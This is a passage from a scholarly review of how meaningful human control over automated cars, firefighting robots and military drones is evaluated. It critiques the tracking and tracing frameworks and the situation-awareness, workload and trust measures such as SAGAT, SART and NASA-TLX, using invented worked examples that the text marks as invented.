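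Heikoop and colleagues conclude that the current progression through the levels of driving automation fails the tracking condition, because the car's behaviour no longer varies with the driver's intentions. They also conclude that at higher levels, designers or control-room operators are better candidates than drivers for satisfying the tracing condition.

This chain begins with the researchers' counts of what a driver would need, not with scores from drivers. They drew these counts from the literature and, where that was insufficient, from their own reasoning. They acknowledge that they have not tested the framework empirically and that some behaviours may matter more than others. If skills deteriorate as they expect, the conclusion about tracing is fairly well supported, but it shows only that drivers are poor candidates, not that any designer is a good one.

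The conclusion about tracking does not follow from the counts, which show how much the driver has to do, not how the car's behaviour would change if the reasons were different. A car that needs fewer skills from its driver may still give cyclists enough room, and it may be better than the driver at carrying out the driver's plan to get home safely.

Later driver research from the same group at Delft University of Technology has a similar gap, because it does not connect a driver's trust or workload with whether the car responds to reasons. Under the heading of personality and tracking, Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a questionnaire on trust in automated driving with 120 respondents. They also report two studies of takeover requests, which found heart-rate variation useful for measuring changes in workload. Each had only one participant, as the pandemic had prevented a large simulator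 study. They describe this research as an initial step towards verifying the tracking condition empirically.

One of their results does matter for tracking. Drivers' intentions did not always match their actions, so an evaluator cannot simply infer a driver's reasons from the driver's interventions. The evaluator needs another way to establish those reasons before testing whether the car responds to them.

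### The evaluation cascade

Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, start from the system instead of the driver's tasks. They list its core components, mainly in the vehicle and the driver, and identify the chain of control through them so an analyst can trace human control. This helps an evaluator decide whom to examine, but someone still has to judge whether those people understand enough.

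The evaluation cascade table, from another paper by Calvert's group, is meant for that judgement. Its four rows set out the six-point rating procedure from the previous section. In the group's published case, a car that either a human or an automated system can drive received the following scores.

| Row | What the assessor rates | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Exertion of operational control | 5 |
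| B | Involvement of a human | 4 |
| C | A person's ability to understand and use the system | 2 |
| D | A person's ability to understand their moral responsibility for it | 2 |

From row B onwards, the assessor compares the row's highest rating with the result of the row above and carries the lower number forward as the "critical score". The critical score of row D is the final result, so this car received 2 out of 5 for tracing.

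The highest ratings can come from different people, and carrying the lower score forward creates another problem. Once understanding of the system has scored 2, the critical score for moral responsibility cannot exceed 2, even if everyone involved understands their responsibility perfectly. A designer who sees only the final 2 cannot tell whether drivers need better instruction about the car, their responsibility or both.

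Santoni de Sio and colleagues explain that rows A and B establish that someone or something operates the vehicle and that a human is involved, while rows C and D address the explicit requirements of tracing. The step from capacity to condition is well argued, because rows C and D nearly restate the definition. The earlier step, rating the driver, is weak because the ratings are an assessor's opinion, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the evaluation subjective. If one assessor gave a driver 2 for understanding and another gave 4, the table would offer no way to decide between them.

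### Putting operator scores into the cascade

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, looked for more objective measures. They considered a robot that searches a burning building and makes ordinary decisions itself. When it classifies a situation as morally sensitive, it passes the decision to a human operator. One such decision is whether to protect firefighters if that means they cannot rescue a victim. The operator can also take back any other decision. The arrangement depends partly on the operator because the robot may fail to recognise a moral decision.

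Five experts discussed six deliberately provocative statements online for about an hour and a half. They came from engineering, law, human factors and computer science, and all had published on meaningful human control. Most considered the cascade valuable, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. All five opposed a pass mark and preferred to aim for the highest possible score.

One of the five experts proposed using situation awareness. This expert suggested asking the operator what the robot might do in a certain circumstance, then letting the robot perform the task and checking the answer, but added that such results are very hard to generalise beyond the situation tested. Verhagen and colleagues built this one expert's suggestion into an evaluation method, so the link between situation awareness and tracing does not represent a consensus among the five.

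Their method keeps the four rows but adds evidence from a simulated task:

- For operational control, the evaluator combines a rating made in advance with the operator's own report of how much control they experienced. The human and the robot get separate ratings, and the higher one counts.
- For involvement, the evaluator pauses the simulation at random moments and asks about the surroundings. The percentage of correct answers is the awareness score.
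- For understanding and use of the robot, the evaluator asks similar questions about the robot's behaviour and decisions, and measures how well the operator steps in when the robot wrongly keeps a moral decision for itself.
- For moral responsibility, the evaluator interviews the operator afterwards and also counts how many outcomes complied with ethical guidelines for firefighting.

The questions about the robot are the best supported part, because tracing requires technical understanding and an operator who repeatedly predicts the robot's behaviour correctly has shown some. How far this supports tracing depends on which situations the simulation includes. If the robot misjudges moral sensitivity mainly in thick smoke and the simulation contains no smoke, the operator could answer every question correctly without knowing about the robot's most dangerous failure.

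In the involvement row, Verhagen and colleagues assume that higher awareness is a sign of higher involvement, but a spectator watching the robot's video feed could answer all the questions about the building without taking part in the operation. Compliance with guidelines is also weak evidence of moral understanding, since a well-programmed robot could produce good outcomes even if its operator thinks only the manufacturer is responsible.

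An evaluator who wants to compare 80 per cent correct with a rating out of 5 also has to convert one into the other. A proportional conversion gives 4, but a stricter evaluator might give 2 because each wrong answer could concern a trapped person. Since the method keeps the lowest number, this choice can determine the final result.

Verhagen and colleagues recommend looking at all the scores. In their example, an overloaded operator has critical scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one has 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator does worse overall but may lack only the ability to interact with the robot, and having the robot communicate less might fix that. The inexperienced operator may be weak in understanding, interaction and moral responsibility, and would need training in all three.

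The experts also raised points that limit what any operator score can show. All five wanted to know why an operator had failed to notice a moral decision, because someone with no means of noticing it should not be held responsible. Several thought the robot's design could itself provide meaningful human control. If they are right, the system could be under such control even if the operator scored poorly, provided that the designer satisfied the conditions.

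### Experienced control and compliance

Van der Waa and colleagues introduced the idea of asking operators how much control they experienced. In 2021 they proposed three measurable dimensions of meaningful human control: experienced control, whether behaviour complies with ethical guidelines, and whether it complies with moral values. According to Verhagen and colleagues, van der Waa's team measured experienced control in an interview where people rated eight statements on five-point scales, covering topics such as time pressure, responsibility and how comfortable they were with their decisions.

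An operator's answer about time pressure is reasonable evidence of how rushed they felt. To treat such answers as evidence of tracing, evaluators would also have to assume that people who feel in control understand the system and their responsibility, but a confident operator may understand neither. Showing tracking would require evidence about how the machine behaves.

The two compliance dimensions are closer to tracking because they concern behaviour and the norms that ought to govern it. But compliance on one occasion does not show that the behaviour depends on the relevant reason. A car that gives a cyclist 1.5 metres complies with the passing distance even if it would have given a row of cones the same distance or was only following a worn lane marking. Similarly, the experts in the firefighting study accepted outcomes in general as indirect evidence of control at most, and two of them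 warned that a single good or bad outcome can mislead.

### When awareness is part of the definition

Researchers on military systems often define control partly by what the operator knows. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) combines earlier proposals into a framework with five facets: awareness, weaponeering (choosing and preparing a suitable weapon), context control, predictability and accountability. Awareness informs weaponeering and context control, and awareness and context control together allow people to predict the effects. Kwik identifies three ways in which awareness fails: the controller may not understand the weapon, may trust it too much, or may know too little about its operating environment. He cites a paper on maintaining human control that Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher wrote for a 2019 NATO workshop on situation awareness and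 decision support.

van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, make the connection even closer. They argue that control is meaningful only if people have enough cognitive resources to exercise it and the system behaves predictably enough where people use it. They then describe patterns of control and the mental state that each requires.

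A person who steers a drone in real time needs situation awareness. In a crew, such as the pilot, sensor operator and others who control a Reaper drone, each member may know only part of the situation as long as the crew together knows all of it. A person who gives instructions beforehand and cannot intervene later needs what van Diggelen and colleagues call anticipatory awareness, the ability to imagine the morally important situations that may arise. In their example, someone plans a drone's route to avoid the sacred buildings in a village but does not foresee a funeral procession. If the drone meets one, control may be lost. A person who gives the machine only a goal must also understand how it turns goals into actions.

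They also widen situation awareness to include ethical and legal facts, such as who would be affected by each possible action. If a drone operator correctly answers 90 per cent of the questions about the surroundings, the drone and the people below, an evaluator who accepts this definition can treat the score as a measure of part of control itself, without a further argument linking awareness to tracing. The score is still incomplete, because the operator also needs working controls and a predictable machine. It would also be the wrong score for a planner who can't intervene after launch, because the planner's ability to anticipate matters more than their knowledge of the present.

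An evaluator who defines meaningful human control as tracking and tracing can conclude much less from the same 90 per cent score. The score supports the claim that one person has some of the necessary technical understanding, but it does not establish whether the drone responds to the relevant reasons. The two evaluators can disagree about whether the drone is under meaningful human control even if they agree on how well the score measures awareness.

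The car that passes cyclists too closely shows where the definitions differ. A driver who sees every cyclist but does not know the legal distance would do well on ordinary awareness questions but fail a test based on the wider definition, so the two definitions largely agree on this case. Another driver might know the distance, realise that the car will pass too closely and have time to steer out, but choose not to because of being late. This driver is aware, has the means to act and is using a predictable car, which seems to satisfy van Diggelen and colleagues' definition. But the cyclist's safety has no effect on what the car and driver together do, so tracking fails if it concerns normative reasons.

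Supporters of the defence definitions could say that this driver is in control and is misusing that control. That description is sensible for assigning blame, but less helpful to someone who wants assurance that the system will treat cyclists properly. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, also criticises the narrow focus on the operator, finding it striking that Kwik's framework leaves out the many other people who can influence a weapon in practice.

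### Which condition the measures serve

Calvert's proposal is the most general of the group. He reviews work on defence, driving and healthcare, derives nine principles and arranges the people who influence a system by their distance from its operation, from the user through designers and trainers to regulators and society. To assess tracing, an analyst identifies each person's place in the chain of control and assesses their knowledge and ability, possibly through a licence or certificate. He does not propose a score for awareness, workload or trust. A licence is also uncertain evidence of present ability, because a driver who passed a test years ago may have lost the skills it certified.

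The table compares the proposals. "By definition" means that the proposal includes the operator's state in the meaning of control.

| Proposal | Measure | Condition it is said to serve | Link argued or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heikoop and colleagues | Counts of the behaviours that drivers need at each level | Tracking and tracing | Argued for tracing, assumed for tracking |
| Santoni de Sio and colleagues, driver research | Trust questionnaire, heart rate during takeovers | Tracking | Assumed |
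| Santoni de Sio and colleagues, cascade | Assessor's ratings of the people involved | Tracing | Argued from the definition, but the ratings are subjective |
| van der Waa and colleagues | Experienced control, compliance with guidelines and values | Control in general | Argued, with no separate link to either condition in Verhagen's summary |
| Verhagen and colleagues | Awareness questions, task performance, interview, outcomes | Tracing | Argued for understanding of the robot, assumed for involvement |
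| Calvert | Knowledge and ability of each person, possibly certified | Tracing | Argued from the definition |
| Kwik | Awareness of the weapon and its environment | Control in five facets | By definition |
| van Diggelen and colleagues | Present or anticipatory awareness, understanding of the system | Control itself | By definition |

When these proposals connect operator measures to one of the two conditions, they mostly connect them to tracing, particularly its requirement for technical understanding. This is unsurprising, because tracing concerns what people know, which evaluators have long experience of testing. Calvert admits that tracking is harder to capture in his framework, since the relevant reasons have to be defined and validated for each system.

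Researchers who try to measure something like tracking tend to examine the machine. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, come from research on trust in automation but propose to assess "responsivity", the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. They grouped 15 items into five criteria, one of which is that the machine should put shared goals, such as a commander's, before the conflicting goals of the person it works with. They connect responsivity with tracking, but had not yet turned the criteria into a rating scale or tested its construct validity with human participants. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe another project, in which Calvert and Mecacci modelled an automated vehicle that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist while taking account of safety and arrival time.

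Verhagen and colleagues also suggest, on philosophical grounds, that measuring tracing alone could verify meaningful human control. They cite Veluwenkamp's argument that tracking cannot determine who is responsible. But Veluwenkamp still treats tracking as a requirement on how the system behaves. An evaluator who measured only tracing might establish who is responsible for the car without finding out that it leaves cyclists only 80 centimetres of space.

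## Judging a situation awareness score

Of the four operator measures, situation awareness is the most directly connected to tracing. How much a score can show about tracing depends on how the evaluator produced it and what the questions covered.

### Three levels and three instruments

The most widely used model, by the engineer Mica Endsley, divides situation awareness into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of a situation, Level 2 is comprehending what they mean for one's goals, and Level 3 is projecting what will happen next. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), a guide for people who test military systems, illustrates the levels with an air traffic controller. The controller perceives each aircraft's identity and position, understands where it is heading and what the weather means for it, and works out whether two courses will cross.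 A failure at any level can lead to a near miss.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, tests this knowledge during a simulation. The evaluator freezes the simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions about the situation. The correct answers come from the simulator's record or from an expert with full knowledge of the scenario. The score is the percentage of questions the operator answers correctly.

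In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task keeps running and the displays stay in view while the operator is asked one question at a time. The operator may put off answering until a convenient moment. The evaluator records the answer's accuracy and the time it took. SPAM is based on the assumption that an aware operator either knows the answer or knows where to look for it.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) relies on the operator's own judgement after the task. In its short form, the operator rates three things from 1 to 7: the demand on their attention (D), the attention they had available (S) and their understanding of the situation (U). The score is U − (D − S). A driver who gives 5 for understanding, 4 for demand and 5 for available attention scores 6. On a quieter road, the same driver might give 2 for demand and the same ratings for the rest. This raises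 the score by a third, to 8, even though the driver understands the situation no better. This is one reason critics often say that SART largely measures workload.

### A worked SAGAT score

The numbers in this example are invented. A driver on a simulated trip supervises the car from the earlier sections. The evaluator freezes the simulation five times and each time asks two questions about each level of situation awareness.

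| Level | Example of a question | Correct (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | How fast is the car going, to within 5 km/h? | 9 of 10 |
| 2, comprehension | Is the van behind getting closer? | 7 of 10 |
| 3, projection | Which vehicle will the car have to slow down for next? | 5 of 10 |

The driver has answered 21 of 30 questions correctly, or 70 per cent. Another driver who got 7 right at every level would have the same score, but the two have different problems. The first sees nearly everything but is poor at anticipating, which matters a great deal for somebody who has to step in before a collision. Separate scores for each level can also show how automation affects people. *Scientific Measurement* recounts an early experiment in which operators had lower Level 2 awareness under full automation than under partial automation or none.

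Ten questions per level are too few to give a precise score. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 5 correct answers out of 10 runs from about 24 to 76 per cent, and the real uncertainty is greater because two questions from the same freeze are not independent. If all the Level 2 questions had yes-or-no answers, even a driver who guessed every time would get at least 7 right in about one trip out of six.

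### How well the instruments work

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared how often SAGAT and SPAM scores detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, for instance between novices and experts or between two displays. SAGAT did so in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies. In the 64 studies that used it as intended, with real freezes, enough participants and an analysis by level or by question, the figure was 94 per cent. The figure for SPAM was 64 per cent.

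These figures are good evidence that SAGAT responds to changes in what people know. They may overstate how sensitive it is, because journals tend to prefer studies that find a difference, and Endsley was assessing her own invention. But some of the failures may be due to a mistaken prediction rather than the instrument.

Endsley also looked for side effects and found that SPAM had harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of the 15 studies that used it. None of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for such effects found any. SPAM scores also correlated with workload. She suggests that operators can look up answers to SPAM questions on their displays, and that those who postpone a question answer it when they are less busy. For a supervisor, though, knowing where to look may be nearly as useful as knowing the answer. SAGAT is hard to use outside a simulator because it requires freezing the task.

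There is much less evidence on reliability. A 2022 review by Priambodo and colleagues includes a study of nursing students in which the internal consistency of SAGAT, or how closely people's results on different questions correlate, ranged from .373 to .723. Researchers commonly want at least .70. A low value suggests that the total score has no clear meaning. The individual questions may still be good, since a driver may know the car's speed without knowing what the van will do.

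Self-ratings agree poorly with these tests of knowledge. In Endsley's 2020 comparison, a few studies showed a moderate correlation between SART and SAGAT or SPAM scores, but most showed no significant one. With 20 participants, a correlation has to exceed about .44 to be significant, so some of these results could conceal a weak relation, but two measures of the same thing should correlate more strongly than that. Self-ratings did correlate with people's confidence and workload, and people who have just performed well tend to rate their awareness more highly. These results are understandable because a driver who never saw the cyclist does not know that they missed anything. A high SART score alone is therefore evidence that the driver felt aware, and *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* warns testers not to rely on surveys when awareness is critical to a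 system.

Even a sound score only partly predicts performance. The meta-analysis *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which covers 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. A meta-analysis by Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022), which asked whether situation awareness captures the psychological processes behind performance at all, found a significant but weak association for SART. A good score therefore makes a good decision more likely but does not guarantee one, and an evaluator cannot infer from an uneventful trip that the driver was aware.

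### Is situation awareness a real thing?

Some researchers think the concept of situation awareness is defective. John Flach warned in 1995 that explanations based on it easily become circular. An investigator infers from a pilot's error that the pilot had lost situation awareness, then uses that loss to explain the error. In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel described several concepts in the field as folk models, meaning familiar labels used in place of an explanation, without breaking behaviour down into anything more measurable. Their main example was complacency, but they made a similar charge against situation awareness. They argued that such labels are hard to refute because almost any error can count as an instance.

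Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness has an objective standard, because one can check an operator's beliefs against the actual state of the world. They also reviewed evidence that awareness differs from attention, memory, workload, decision making and performance. These can still affect one another. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* that awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose in a task where people inspected a site with unmanned vehicles.

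The reply succeeds for SAGAT because the outcome of the trip does not determine the score. A driver can answer wrongly and arrive safely, or answer correctly and crash. The reply does not justify concluding from a crash that the driver must have been unaware, which is the reasoning Flach objected to.

The reply also does not settle which facts an operator ought to know. The actual state of a road includes even the colour of every parked car, so a test designer has to choose which facts matter. The designer must choose beforehand, without the knowledge an investigator has after an accident of which fact turned out to matter.

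Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and others have proposed a different remedy, which is to treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people, tools and displays. That may be a better basis for designing a control room, but it would be of little use for tracing, which requires one person with the necessary understanding.

### What the questions leave out

Designers of SAGAT questions usually start with a goal-directed task analysis. They interview experts about the operator's goals, list the decisions each goal involves, and work out what information the operator needs for those decisions at each level of situation awareness. This keeps the questions relevant to the job as the experts see it. If the goals are to arrive on time and avoid collisions, the questions will be about speeds, positions and gaps. They may not cover whether a cyclist has the legal 1.5 metres of clearance, because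 a car can pass at 80 centimetres without hitting anyone.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a driver answers all 30 questions about speeds and positions correctly. The evaluator then adds ten more, such as how much room the car will leave the next cyclist, whether that is lawful, and who would be hurt if the car drifted to the left. The driver gets 3 of them right. The combined score is 33 out of 40, or 82.5 per cent, which many readers of a test report would consider good. The original 100 per cent was a fair measure of what it covered, but it did not cover the people at risk, so in Messick's terms it underrepresented the construct.

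In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked people to imagine commanding a spacecraft in orbit around Mars and to decide, with advice from an AI, whether a probe should land. Most participants first judged whether conditions were safe from the positions of navigation satellites, the weather and the angle of entry. Some also had to answer questions such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Neither task covered anyone who might be harmed, which is reasonable when an uncrewed probe lands on an empty planet. But if another team adapted the questions for a capsule landing near a village, people could answer them all without knowing that the village was there.

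Srivastava and colleagues measured shared awareness by whether the person and the computer agreed, which is a weaker standard than whether the person was right. In the second half of the study the computer judged the landing path correctly only 60 per cent of the time, so anyone who always agreed with it would have shared its mistakes. Participants who received information about the conditions first were better at recognising where the computer went wrong.

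The questions about satellites and weather were meant to make participants think about the information, not to test them. Questions about people at risk could have the same effect. A driver asked about cyclists at the first freeze will probably look out for them during the rest of the trip, so later answers will overstate the driver's normal awareness. The evaluator can reduce this problem by mixing such questions with many others or saving them for the last freeze.

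Tests of morally relevant awareness seem to be rare. Verhagen and colleagues come closest with their firefighting robot. They call a situation morally sensitive if someone's actions in it can affect another person's welfare, rights or values. With the Rotterdam fire service, they wrote a questionnaire that describes situations by features such as the number of victims, how long the fire has burned and how long the building will resist collapse. People rate each situation on a seven-point scale from "not morally sensitive" to "extremely morally sensitive", name the features that mattered most, and explain what change would have altered their rating. The aim is to give the robot a statistical model for recognising when to hand a decision to a human.

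An evaluator could take questions for the human operator from the same list of features. SAGAT works well for questions with a definite answer, such as "How many victims are in the part of the building that the robot is about to leave?" It works less well for "Is this situation morally sensitive?", because the operator's answer could only be scored against the opinions of the people who filled in the questionnaire. An operator who disagrees with them may be insensitive, or may have noticed something they overlooked.

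Verhagen and colleagues published their proposal before carrying out their user study. They treat stepping in as the sign that an operator recognised a moral decision, but an operator who does not step in may have missed the victim, or may have noticed the victim but been too busy to act. A freeze at that moment could distinguish these cases.

### Seeing the hazard and knowing what the car will do

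If the driver is the person who is supposed to satisfy the tracing condition, they have to know what is happening on the road, understand what the car can and will do about it, and recognise that others may hold them responsible for the result. A driver can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others, but an overall score can easily fail to distinguish them.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that seeing a hazard differs from understanding the system. Its three test-track experiments involved 106 Volvo Cars employees. Each participant spent 30 minutes supervising a car that followed another vehicle, steering and keeping its distance almost perfectly. The vehicle in front then swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the participant about three seconds to avoid the object. The object had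 also been briefly visible from a bend some 14 seconds earlier.

The car braked by itself in the first experiment but not in the other two, where 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object. Sixteen of the 76 had read a two-page manual about their role as supervisors. The other 60 had half an hour of training, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they were responsible for intervening. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road. Half of the trained drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of these 30 crashed, as did seven of the other 30. Seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel in the moments before the crash.

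Most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that it would not act. One who had read only the manual "did not know that I should act on my own". Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers supervising a car must look at the hazard and also understand when they need to act.

Some details weaken the result a little. Victor and colleagues report that all 21 drivers who crashed had their eyes on the object, but 38 per cent of the trained drivers who crashed had looked away in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who did not crash. Ordinary inattention may therefore have contributed to some of the crashes. Ten of the 21 also reported that they had not noticed the object until the vehicle in front swerved, although they had been looking towards it in the bend. Looking towards an object therefore does not prove even Level 1 awareness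 of it. The participants also knew that they were in an experiment, with two test leaders in the car, and some thought that hitting the object would not be dangerous, so the 28 per cent crash rate may not apply to public roads.

The general finding is still plausible. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* also found that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded, although its 76 participants may well be the same people. A separate simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found that drivers supervising automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than drivers in manual control. They were not consistently slower to look at the hazards. Only one comparison of first glances showed a difference, which may be due to chance.

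Nobody stopped Victor's drivers to ask them SAGAT questions, so we do not know how they would have scored. A driver might have correctly named the object ahead and its distance, but wrongly answered "What will the car do if it meets that object?" Because this question is about the near future, a defender of Endsley's model can fairly say that drivers who expected the car to brake lacked Level 3 awareness. But a particular test will detect this mistake only if its designer included questions about what the automation will fail to do.

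The timing of the questions also matters. The trained drivers might have done very well in a written quiz straight after their lesson, since the trainer had just told them that the car did not detect objects on the road. Half an hour of faultless driving by the car seems to have led some of them to believe that it did. An evaluator who wants evidence that a driver understands the car should therefore ask during the drive, after the driver has had time to come to trust it.

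Recognition of responsibility is harder to test in this format. During a freeze, the evaluator could ask, "Whose job is it to avoid that object?" and mark the answer against the role the manufacturer assigned. A wrong answer would be important evidence against tracing to that driver. A correct answer would show that the driver knows the official arrangement, but not that they understand why others could legitimately blame them for a crash, or that three seconds is enough time for such blame to be fair.

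### What the score contributes to tracing and to tracking

A SAGAT score can be evidence for the technical understanding that tracing requires if it comes from questions about what the system will do, including when it fails. The evaluator should report these answers separately from those about the surroundings, which mostly show that the operator was paying attention. A SPAM score can also be evidence of technical understanding if the operator cannot simply read the answers off the displays. A SART score is not suitable for this purpose because it reflects how aware the operator felt. Whichever score is used, the evaluator needs separate evidence of moral understanding.

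SAGAT scores an operator's answers against the actual situation, whereas tracking depends on whether the system behaves as the relevant reasons require. Suppose the evaluator freezes the simulation as the car approaches a cyclist and asks how much room it will leave. The driver correctly answers 80 centimetres, which is less than the law requires, and gains a point. If engineers then corrected the car to leave 1.5 metres, a driver who had not heard about the change would still answer 80 centimetres and lose the point, even though the system would be responding better to the cyclist's safety.

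Asking whether 80 centimetres is lawful would not solve this, because the driver could correctly answer that it is not, earn another point and still let the car carry on. If the driver steered out instead, the car's path would be the evidence of tracking, and an evaluator could measure it without asking the driver.

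## Judging workload and trust scores

An evaluator can mark a SAGAT answer right or wrong by comparing it with the simulation, but cannot check workload and trust scores this way. A driver who says that supervising the car was easy, or that they trust it, is reporting an experience or an attitude. To use that report as evidence about control, an evaluator needs to know what else tends to be true of people who give it.

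### Scoring workload

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is the most widely used workload questionnaire. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, based it on 16 experiments that ranged from simple laboratory tasks to supervisory control and simulated flight. After a task, the operator rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The operator then compares the aspects in 15 pairs and chooses the more relevant one in each. Each aspect's weight is the number of times the operator chose it.

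The ratings below are invented, for a driver who has just supervised the automated car for half an hour.

| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Own performance | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Effort | 25 | 4 | 100 |
| Frustration | 20 | 1 | 20 |

The weighted score is 360 ÷ 15 = 24. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a review for human-computer interaction researchers, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) explain that the weights make little difference and that the recommended score is now the plain average of the six ratings, which is 20 here.

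The performance scale is a known source of error because it runs from good to poor, while the other five run from low to high. This driver's 15 means they thought they had done well. If they had overlooked the reversal and marked 85 to express the same opinion, their average would have been almost 32.

A score of 20 is also hard to interpret. Babaei and colleagues cite one review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, and another that found two groups of people who had done nothing but wait and still scored 12.0 and 14.8. The supervising driver's score is therefore closer to those of the people who were waiting than to the average. There is also evidence that equal steps on the scale do not correspond to equal steps in workload, so a score of 40 would not mean twice the workload.

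Physiological measures don't rely on the operator's opinion. Evaluators record signals that change with mental demand, such as heart rate variability, the brain's electrical activity (EEG) or how long the eyes rest on each point. Other things change these signals too. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices*, a review, mentions a study in which people's hearts beat faster because they were squatting.

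A third method is to give the operator a second task and see how much capacity is left for it. In a driving simulator, the participant might hear a beep every four to eight seconds and press a button as fast as possible. Slower presses suggest that driving is taking up more of the person's capacity, but a driver may also be slow simply because they are turning the wheel. This physical delay matters less for a driver who is only supervising.

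### How weakly the measures agree

If the three methods measured the same thing, a person who scored high on one would usually score high on the others. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* with 150 people who operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. In four scenarios, the participants watched for threats, changes in the scene, or both at once. The researchers recorded brain activity, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, heart activity and eye movements, and asked the participants to rate their workload.

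Several measures responded to differences between the scenarios, and the individual measures were reliable, but the statistical analysis found no general workload factor behind them. *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber, 2014) had reported the same pattern: several factors, each belonging to a single bodily system.

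Workload measures can move in opposite directions. Researchers commonly read a less variable heart rate as a sign of high workload, but *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) describes experiments in which harder tasks made the heart rate more variable.

Two questionnaires may agree little better than a questionnaire and a heart monitor. Babaei and colleagues had 98 people type sentences with a single key, pressing it when the right group of letters lit up. In the hard version, the lights moved twice as fast and people needed about twice as many steps for each character. The average NASA-TLX score was 48 for people who did the hard version and 52 for those who did the easy one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The scores correlated only .23 with scores from a newer questionnaire, which covers 17 separate mental resources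 such as short-term memory. Different people did the two versions, so differences in how people use a rating scale may have hidden a real effect. But most studies in that field have far fewer participants, so they would be even less likely to find one.

NASA-TLX scores also predict performance poorly. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock list ten results from demanding tasks, and people who reported a higher workload performed significantly worse in only four of them. In a simulator study of 173 drivers under tiring conditions, the overall score correlated .00 with how much the car wandered in its lane and .02 with how quickly drivers reacted to a hazard. With that many drivers, a true correlation much above .17 is unlikely.

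*Objective Assessment of Cognitive Workload in Surgery*, a systematic review that used questionnaires as its standard, gives the sensitivity to changes in workload as 100 per cent for EEG, 90 per cent for eye measures and 76 per cent for heart measures. These figures are compatible with the results above. When an operation becomes much harder, surgeons may on average report more workload and show more brain activity, even if the surgeon who reports the most workload is not the one with the most brain activity. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues advise particular caution about individual operators, and claims about control are usually about individuals, such as whether the person responsible for a particular car could have stepped in.

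Researchers disagree about how to interpret workload scores. De Winter had earlier proposed using them to predict things people care about, without assuming that workload itself exists. In *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, de Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014) replied that workload is relative to the person and that a questionnaire alone cannot capture it. They compared it to lifting a box, which takes the same force for everyone but is harder for someone less fit. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) argues that critics who call such measures invalid ignore extensive research into how the methods differ.

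De Winter holds that a score is worth having only if it predicts an outcome. This position appeals to engineers who have errors or crashes to predict. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to use the score as evidence of meaningful human control, because an evaluator who has never measured tracking or tracing cannot know whether workload predicts either of them.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

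Two drivers could have the same NASA-TLX score of 20 after very different trips. One may have watched the road throughout while the car handled everything smoothly, while the other stopped supervising after ten minutes and answered some messages.

Drivers could honestly report a low workload whether they were watching the road or doing something else. *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) reports 103 interviews with people who used Tesla's driver assistance systems in 2022. One said that Autopilot made it possible to pay more attention to the surroundings. Another had written an entire email while driving, knowing that the camera in that model did not monitor for this.

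A low workload score can also come from ignorance. *Measurement of Mental Workload in Clinical Medicine* notes that novices may have a lower workload than more experienced trainees because they do not yet appreciate the difficulties they face. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know that the car leaves only 80 centimetres for cyclists has one less thing to worry about. If an instructor explained the problem, the driver would probably find supervision harder and report a higher workload. Despite the worse score, the driver would be better placed to satisfy the tracing condition.

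People can also make a task easier or harder for themselves. In a simulator study cited by Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, drivers reported less effort when the lanes were wider, but they drove considerably faster. A designer who looked only at the effort ratings would have missed this.

The other methods do not remove the ambiguity. The driver who has stopped supervising has spare capacity and may press the button quickly at every beep. Heart rate can also mislead. The clinical review describes a person whose heart rate was high during the uneventful part of a simulation, apparently because they expected trouble, and fell towards normal once trouble came.

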